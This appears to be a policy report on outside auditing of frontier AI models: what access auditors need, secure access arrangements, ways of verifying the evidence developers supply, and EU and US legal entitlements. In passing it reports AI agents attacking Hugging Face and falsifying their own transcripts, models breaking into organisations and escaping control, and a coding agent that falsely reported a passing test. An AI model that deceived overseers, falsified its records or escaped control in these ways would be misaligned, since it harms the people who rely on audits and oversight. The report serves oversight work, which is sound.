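An auditor who can't yet name the problem should first ask for generous query access, because it takes few resources and auditors found the most with it in the largest comparison. Requests for activations or fine-tuning are easier to justify when the auditor suspects concealment, since a model that hides something may give the same outputs as one that doesn't. None of these experiments tested whether a full attribution graph would have revealed more than a probe or a reader did.

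Access to training data can let auditors confirm a suspected cause of a model's behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The activation reader suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and found such examples when they searched the data. An outsider with the same reader but no access to the data could have made the same guess, but could not have confirmed it.

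## Running these methods without taking the weights or data away

An auditor can use a model's weights or search its training data without owning a copy. Lawyers inspected OpenAI's data this way, in a guarded room. Casper and colleagues proposed similar rooms for auditors, or software that runs the auditor's calculations on a model without letting anyone copy it. Any such arrangement must protect what the developer fears losing and still allow the computation the method needs.

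### What developers fear losing

A leak of the weights is the hardest kind to undo, because anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safety training and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this leak as a case of accidental exposure. The three wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI developers. The paper includes a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "High" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

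| What the auditor gets | Use in the three methods | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and raw traces | Reasoning review | Bypassing the model's safeguards |
| Permission to read activations and weights | Circuit tracing, influence estimation | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Permission to change activations or weights | Testing a circuit, retraining experiments | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the audit |
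| Training data | Influence estimation | Copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure |

Hurel and colleagues give raw traces and other outputs only a medium rating for theft, which could happen through distillation. They call all their ratings indicative, and not all the incidents they cite involved evaluators. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but it is a better argument against sending out files than against letting auditors use a model that stays on the developer's machines.

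Details of training data can also leak. A contractor for Anthropic once left a folder unsecured that contained guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning, although there is no evidence that anyone misused it. Customers' conversations are even more sensitive.

Developers also fear that evaluators working inside the company will take what they learn to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The two sides have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having employees watch them work. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who reviews several companies could pass on know-how unintentionally.

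The last objection is that audits take staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, check what auditors take off-site and answer questions, and the few who know how may be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison for each audit. Having employees watch evaluators all day would take more staff time.

### Working on the developer's premises

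For on-site work, the developer gives evaluators a desk, a company laptop and temporary accounts. Evaluators use the same internal tools as the staff, and the developer checks what they take away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, considered this the most secure option but "currently unfeasible", because no international body could require it and governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies. Tlaie and Farrell expected voluntary visits instead, and some had begun by late 2026.

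Six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026). They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Without the architecture, an evaluator could still use Anthropic's circuit tracing tools, but could not easily check that the tools represent every part of the model.

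OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment and for settling disputes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

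- Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, with access to selected models and training data.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).
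- Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, will analyse models during training.

Goodfire's work is the closest of the four to circuit tracing, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is more like a contractor than an auditor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot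 falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the partners are credible.

### An interface to the model's internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that lets researchers run experiments inside large open-weight models without having the hardware for them. They write the experiments with a software library called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes how the two work together:

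1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names the points in the model to read or change, such as the output of one layer's MLP.
2. NNsight turns the experiment into a graph of operations, separate from the model's own code.
3. With one setting changed, it sends this graph to NDIF instead of running it on the researcher's computer.
4. NDIF runs the model on its own chips and carries out the researcher's operations along the way. These can include backward passes, changes to activations and even training.
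5. The researcher gets back the results.

Circuit tracing needs all of this except the training. Each node takes its own backward pass, so at half a second of delay per request, a graph with 7,500 nodes would add about an hour of waiting. Sending the whole procedure as one experiment avoids that wait.

NDIF doesn't have to keep its models' weights secret, but a developer would. If an auditor could see the exact inputs and outputs of a linear layer, they could work out its weights. Such a layer computes y = Wx, where x has d numbers. After collecting d independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as Y, the auditor can solve for

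W = YX⁻¹

About 8,192 well-chosen tokens would be enough to reverse engineer a layer with 8,192 inputs. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could make this possible.

The developer can greatly reduce the risk by keeping the calculation on its servers and limiting what leaves them. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the residual stream for a 50,000-token log is about 65 gigabytes. A complete table of the edges between 7,500 nodes is at most 225 megabytes, and a pruned graph is far smaller. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth because it makes large-scale theft slow and easier to notice. A limit of one gigabyte a day would barely affect circuit tracing, but copying a 70-billion-parameter model would take 140 days.

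The interface would also have to reject experiments that return the weights. This requires a list of permitted operations, and each restriction rules out some experiments an honest auditor might want to run.

### Computation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. An audit could use one as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program and inspect its code.
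2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The developer then supplies the key to its encrypted weights or documents, and the auditor sends encrypted test material.
4. The program runs and releases only the results that both sides agreed on.

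The auditor learns which code produced the results without seeing the weights. The enclave can also hide the auditor's test questions from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model on them.

Enclaves suit influence estimation better than circuit tracing. An influence search uses the same program for every query, while someone tracing a circuit keeps revising the experiment, and each revision changes the program's hash and so requires new approval. The developer and auditor could avoid this by approving a general tracing program that accepts prompts and feature numbers as inputs.

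The main technical doubt is whether these methods can handle large models. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising way to keep inputs private, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still considered privacy-preserving tools too inefficient for reliable use on large computations. They also noted that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would remove the need for protected hardware, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

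### Queries that the developer runs

In the simplest arrangement, which needs no new technology, the auditor writes the queries, and the developer's staff run them and send back the results. Some existing reviews work much like this. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence included Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on unpublished evidence.

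This could work well for influence estimation because the calculation can run where the corpus is stored. To investigate the coding agent's false test report, the auditor would send two versions of the log, one ending with the false report and one with an honest report. The developer's machines would run the search, then return the scores and the text of a few hundred top-ranked documents. Five hundred documents of 1,000 tokens each would be at most one token in 20 million from a corpus the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

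Personal data need separate treatment. OpenAI trained Astra partly on users' conversations, so a ban like Anthropic's on customer data could keep auditors from seeing some of the most relevant examples. The developer could include the conversations in the search, give the auditor their scores, and remove names and other identifying details before letting the auditor read them.

Hurel and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular record was in the data. It is a poor fit for influence estimation because the auditor wants to identify particular documents. It could work for estimating the total influence of a large category, such as all work reports that mention a test.

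### Matching the arrangements to the methods

| Arrangement | Circuit tracing | Influence estimation | Reasoning review |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the premises | Possible with the developer's own tools | Possible with enough of the developer's chips | The best fit, since people can read whole runs |
| Interface | The best fit, if it allows backward passes and interventions | Can supply the query's gradient, but not the documents' | Can supply new and edited traces, but not old logs |
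| Secure enclave | Possible with a fixed tracing program | A good fit if the enclave can handle the scale | A monitor can read in private, but people see only what it releases |
| Run by the developer | Gives finished graphs that are hard to test | A good fit, with checks on the corpus | Gives counts and samples, not a full reading |

Reasoning review is the hardest of these methods to do with restricted access because the evidence may be one sentence in millions of tokens. During the six-day inquiry at OpenAI, investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An auditor therefore needs to read the original runs as well as an AI monitor's conclusions.

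Auditors could avoid relying on the developer's own model by running an open-weight monitor on the developer's machines. If 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens each, a monitor with 30 billion parameters would need about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations to read them once, or roughly 110 hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. This leaves out the extra computation for attention over long passages. The computation is manageable, so the greater problem is how well the monitor judges the transcripts.

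### Who pays for the computing

No single rule has emerged for who pays for outside evaluations. OpenAI paid the computing costs of the Hugging Face investigation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, but it has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funding.

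A nonprofit could pay for a Gemma 2 9B transcoder, whose estimated computing time would cost about $15,000 at $4 an hour. But a gradient search of a full pretraining corpus would cost millions, so the developer will usually have to provide the computing time for influence estimation. The developer could compute the document gradients once and let several auditors search them.

A developer that supplies the chips can also slow an audit by supplying too few. The agreement should therefore state how many chip-hours the auditor will get and let the auditor decide how to use them.

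### Where the two proposals disagree

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Hurel and colleagues adopt these labels but assign some materials to different levels.

| Material | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | AL1 | AL2 |
| The developer's standing instructions to the model | AL1 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 | AL2 |
| Selected activations | AL3 | AL2 |
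| Training data | A detailed breakdown at AL3 | The full data at AL3 |

Neither proposal is consistently stricter. They differ mainly on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards can probably handle any remaining risks. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in the riskiest group, along with every other way of changing a model's internals.

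That group is too broad to settle what an auditor should get. Changing an activation to test a circuit affects one run, while fine-tuning produces a lasting copy that may have lost its safety training. But the developer can keep that copy on its own servers and delete it after the audit. OpenAI has let ordinary customers fine-tune some of its models this way, although an auditor may need to do so without the usual filters on training data. Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend "sandboxed fine-tuning", in which the copy is isolated from other systems. With that protection, Charnock and colleagues' view seems more convincing.

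They are less optimistic about full white-box access. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model, and they reserved it for AL3. Circuit tracing requires at least AL3, the lowest of their levels that provides gradients. None of their levels is enough for influence estimation, because they provide only a breakdown of the data and not the documents that the method scores.

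### Checking that the evidence is genuine

In all four arrangements, the auditor depends on the developer to connect the right model and the right data. Companies already offer written assurances. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company can be held accountable if such a statement is false, but the auditor has not checked it. Most stronger checks are still proposals.

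| Check | What it can establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The auditor is using the file the developer registered | Easy to compute, but doesn't show which file the public service runs |
| Comparison with the public service | The two models behave alike on the tested prompts | Possible with ordinary queries |
| Signed record from an enclave | A particular program ran on particular weights | Uncertain for very large models in 2025 |
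| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed a record after it entered the log | Feasible, with unresolved problems of scale and integration |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation is correct, without revealing its inputs | Not shown to scale to leading models in 2025 |

The maturity judgements for the last three come from Tlaie and Farrell, so later work may have overtaken them.

**Activations.** An auditor can test whether the values the developer supplies are consistent with each other. If a gradient predicts that a small change to an activation will raise a token's logit by 0.02, the auditor can make the change and check whether the logit rises by that amount. This would catch a developer that invented the numbers, but not one that had connected the auditor to a different, working model.

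To check whether the audited model is the one the public uses, the auditor can send the same prompts to both. If both return token probabilities, these should agree closely. If the public service returns only text, the auditor needs repeated samples. When one model answers "yes" 60% of the time and the other 50%, 400 answers from each will usually reveal the difference. A mismatch can occur without deception, because the public service may add hidden instructions or filters, or the developer may have changed the model since the audit. Charnock and colleagues consider such changes a particular risk in long evaluations before a release.

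The developer could register a hash of every training document before training. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had edited the list, but not that it was complete, since the developer might have trained on documents it never registered. Planting test documents in the copy that the developer searches, as described earlier, checks how well the search works, but it also can't reveal training documents missing from that copy.

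A stricter check would repeat part of the training. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random. The developer's machines then start from the earlier one and train on the documents listed for that interval. If the list is complete, the result should match the later checkpoint, apart from rounding error. If the developer had hidden documents from 5% of the intervals, 20 random checks would have a 64% chance of including at least one of those intervals. With 1,000 intervals, those checks would take 2% of the original training computation. They would also require the training code, the exact order of the data and the state of the optimiser.

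A tamper-evident log of traces stores each new record with a hash of the one before it, so a later deletion or edit breaks the chain of hashes. The chain does not show whether a record was true when it entered the log. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the software that writes the log has to run where the agent can't access it.

The auditor can also have the model calculate the probability of each token in a supplied trace. If someone has cut or replaced a sentence, the text around the change may be unusually improbable. This test would probably miss a trace that the same model had rewritten entirely, so it works best alongside the token counts and a second record of the run.

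## What laws and voluntary agreements entitle auditors to see

A developer can give auditors access to its offices, servers or training data, but auditors are entitled to very little of this access. The European Commission can demand a model's weights. State laws in California and New York require developers to publish or report safety information, but they don't give anyone the right to inspect a model. The testing agreements of the British and American government institutes are voluntary, and so are the positions that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to embedded evaluators.

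| Instrument | Who benefits | Activations and weights | Training corpus | Raw traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission | Information about them | Not named; possible if needed to assess compliance | Not named; possible on the same condition |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with its 2026 regulation | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes | Not named | Not named, but the Commission can generate new ones |
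| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer engages | Activations and gradients "as appropriate"; weights not named | "Relevant" data, as appropriate | Yes, as appropriate |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state and the public, through reports | No | No | No |
| Agreements with CAISI and the UK institute | The institutes | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation |
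| White House accord | External auditors | No enforceable right | No enforceable right | No enforceable right |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR employees | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have, without the architecture | Not specified | Transcripts of runs |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four organisations | Checkpoints, if the assessment needs them | Yes, on the same condition | Not specified |

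### What the Commission may demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission two powers over general-purpose models, a category that includes the large language models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under the first, in *Article 91*, the Commission can require a developer to supply its documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

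The wording of Article 91 seems broad enough to cover saved traces and training documents, although it mentions neither. The Commission could request the traces of an incident, or the rollouts and rewards from one stage of reinforcement learning, if it needed them to judge compliance. It would find it harder to justify demanding a whole training corpus, because the developer could reply that samples, or a search on its own machines, would be enough.

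Article 92 allows the European Commission to test the model itself. It may do so if the answers it received under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The article mentions access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued that this did not include the weights.

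The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, leaves much less room for that argument. The Commission can now request:

- the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model
- permission to inspect and modify the state of the system while it runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

That is enough for circuit tracing, including the interventions that test a circuit. If the developer's staff use a transcoder, the clause about employees gives the Commission a good argument for using it too.

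Under the regulation, the Commission can also set a minimum speed and throughput, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for the work. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, which keeps the developer from learning the test questions. But the Commission must specify what it wants in a separate decision for each evaluation, and the access must suit that evaluation's aims.

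The regulation's list does not include training data. The Commission could rely on the clause about employees, some of whom can presumably search the corpus, or on the developer's duty to give access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation requires. The developer would probably reply that a corpus is not an element of a model. The Commission could instead request documents under Article 91. But influence estimation requires having the weights and the training documents in one place, along with a lot of computing time, and neither article clearly obliges a developer to provide that combination.

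Raw traces should be easier to get. With the weights, the Commission can generate new ones in full by running the model. It can also request old ones under Article 91 if the developer kept them.

Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these rights. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible test of independence, but it counts against the people with the most practice. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading developers on tests before release, and METR, Transluce and Goodfire have agreements with OpenAI. The regulation does not automatically exclude people with such ties. The Commission can also draw on its scientific panel.

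### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. So far it has asked questions but, as far as is publicly known, has not used Article 92 to test a model.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Commission.

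The summer's hacking incidents led to further requests. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and had questioned Anthropic about its models' break-ins at three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission judged them insufficient.

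It then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This matters for reasoning review because a regulator's right to read traces is less useful if the models write down less of their reasoning.

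The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The regulation allows the Commission to evaluate a model before opening formal proceedings. An open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged it to move on to evaluations.

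Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute, because they happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a developer's loss of control over a model affects the EU's internal market.

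Whether the Act covers unreleased models matters a great deal to auditors. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the outside investigators could not run it. If the Act does not cover such a model, the Commission has no right to access it either. The Commission has a stronger claim to access models that later go on sale, because the code of practice explicitly includes development before a model reaches the market.

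After US export control orders, the Commission had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A right to the weights has limited use if another government can delay the developer's compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has about 125 staff, but the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 200 to implement the Act, including 100 in the office's safety unit.

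The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for examining models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If developers agree to run their models there, or the Commission orders them to, Commission staff would depend less on the developers' machines.

### The code of practice and external evaluators

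Evaluators engaged by a developer cannot use the Commission's powers. The relevant text for them is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the Act. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the drafters expected the duties to fall on about 5 to 15 companies.

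Appendix 3.4 of the chapter sets out what "model evaluation teams" should receive:

- access to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, "as appropriate"
- the version of the model with the fewest safety measures
- information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), relevant training data and past test results, again as appropriate
- enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most risks and methods
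- adequate computing budgets, staff and engineering support

Apollo Research describe this as the standard for in-house evaluators, but the code also extends it to outsiders. Appendix 3.5 promises independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources under the same Appendix 3.4. This does not override the developer's background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights. On paper, then, outsiders should get what insiders get, and more time than the week or so that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

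The list would support much of the work the three methods require. Gradients and activations are enough to build an attribution graph, even though the code does not mention weights. The list does not include permission to change activations, so testing the graph would require a further agreement. Relevant training data might include post-training demonstrations and rollouts, where an evaluator would probably start looking for the source of an assistant's habits.

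The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the provision because the developer decides first what is appropriate. For a cybersecurity test, it might conclude that outputs and traces are enough. The Commission could challenge that decision, but the evaluator has no right to appeal it. The appendix also tells developers to consider the security risks of deeper access, which gives a reluctant company a credible reason to offer less.

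A developer can skip external evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, a model that has already passed the full process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different risk, so a new flagship model would rarely qualify. The second is when the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

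The developer also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. This protection serves the same purpose as the Commission's power to switch off logging.

The code's evaluations must concern systemic risks. It lists four that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The coding agent that falsely reported a passing test does not obviously fit any of them. An evaluator who wanted its rollouts would have to argue that the false report was a sign of deception, which the code lists among the possible sources of loss of control.

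### American laws and agreements

American state laws mostly require developers to describe their safety work, not to let others inspect it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. The report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators helped assess those risks. This disclosure can reveal that an outside evaluation was limited or absent, but the law does not require developers to commission one. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

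New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on written safety plans and incident reports. Neither law gives outside auditors a right to activations, weights, training data or traces.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. The value of an audit requirement depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor may need only documents and interviews to confirm that a company followed its own safety plan, but would need the model, and perhaps its data, to confirm the plan's technical claims.

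Two bills in California's legislature concern AI auditors. AB 1405 deals with a public register of auditors, and SB 813 deals with state-approved private bodies that would verify the safety of AI systems. Such rules could raise the quality of audits, but a registered auditor would still need a developer's permission to look inside a model.

At the federal level, CAISI tests models by agreement. In 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised access to major new models before and after release, which doesn't amount to a right to the weights or the corpus. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable,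 so an auditor could not go to court over it if a company refused to provide a document.

The government could also use its position as a customer. Apollo Research suggests using two sections of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence law, to set evaluation standards for the advanced models that agencies buy for high-stakes uses. A developer could still refuse deeper access, but it would risk losing the contract.

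### What developers have granted voluntarily

The UK AI Security Institute has no rules to enforce and depends on developers' consent. The leaders of the EU drafting group still present it as an example for the Commission to follow, because it recruited leading specialists from AI companies by offering higher pay, hiring faster and approaching candidates directly. The Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to hand over its weights but has too few people to examine them.

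Voluntary access to traces appears to have widened in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues listed raw traces among the materials for the most basic level of audit, but knew of only early pilots of such audits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May, four developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw traces. This kind of access probably grew first because developers can share traces without exposing model weights or training data.

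Anthropic and OpenAI then promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and both have begun doing so. The materials OpenAI says it may share with them include training data, which few outsiders had seen before. But Mother Jones reports that information can be withheld on grounds such as security and intellectual property. Those grounds are broad enough to cover almost anything an auditor might request.

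The two companies can also decline to renew the agreements. An evaluator who publishes a damaging report therefore cannot be sure of seeing the next model, whereas the Commission can seek access again by issuing a new decision.

### Parity with the developer's own staff

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, proposed that external evaluators receive at least the raw traces, intermediate activations, the relevant tools, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with weaker safeguards. They also proposed parity, meaning that external evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to whatever the developer relied on in its own evaluation. The developer could refuse only if it showed that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

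The main advantage of parity is that the law doesn't have to list techniques. For example, because Anthropic steered Mythos Preview in its own tests, its external evaluators would be entitled to steer it too. Parity also counters the claim that deeper access is impractical, since the developer has already built and used the tools.

Under parity, however, a developer that never examines its model's activations would not have to give evaluators access to them beyond the proposed minimum. A company might even avoid an informative internal test because it would have to let outsiders repeat it. Parity also would not guarantee access to the training corpus unless the developer had searched it as part of its own evaluation. A fixed minimum is therefore essential, but the one that Apollo Research and AVERI propose does not include training data.

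They suggest that the Commission could adopt these standards without a new law by issuing guidelines on what counts as "state of the art" access under the code. That would narrow the meaning of "as appropriate", the phrase in the code that most needs narrowing.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit should provide. Each level involves more time and deeper access than the one below.

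| Level and duration | Model internals | Training data | Traces and logs | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months | Logits only | Statements about the training process | Raw traces | Already |
| AAL-2: months at least | Partial access, for example to look for concealed abilities | Subsets | Samples of training and test logs as well | Early to mid-2026 |
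| AAL-3: several years | White-box access to all models | Yes | Detailed logs with cryptographic records of their origin | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: continuous | The weights, with checks on the hardware | Yes | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-2 and above depend on investment in protecting confidential material, standardising methods and developing new technology.

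An AAL-1 auditor could do reasoning review but would have to accept most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably assists with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests, which could expose a company that published only its favourable results. From AAL-3 upward, the auditor would have the materials for all three methods and the authority to investigate any area of concern. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers, to detect a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

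Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every leading company met that goal, no auditor could search a complete corpus. An AAL-2 auditor could still look for false test reports in samples of the training logs, which may be a better place to start.

The arrangements of late 2026 do not fit these levels neatly. METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, which suggests AAL-3, but they cannot see the model's architecture. Apollo Research may receive training data from OpenAI, but for a project lasting only four months. The levels are more useful for reporting what an audit could and could not detect than for describing current practice.

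### What developers object to

Developers' main objection to deeper access is the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and probably from others that have not made it public. They agree that many details should stay confidential, but note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Companies could show highly sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

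The risk of theft justifies controls on how auditors work, but it doesn't justify withholding all internal access, because auditors can work on the developer's servers. The EU's rules likewise attach conditions to access. Experts the Commission appoints must protect business secrets and maintain security protocols, and external evaluators under the code must meet similar requirements.

The objection about cost is stronger at the higher levels. An AAL-3 audit would occupy a lead auditor for years, along with many subcontractors and the developer's own staff. Brundage and colleagues accept that a lower level may be better value where a mistaken audit would do little harm. They would reserve the higher levels for the risks that worry people most and for companies with strong incentives to cut corners.
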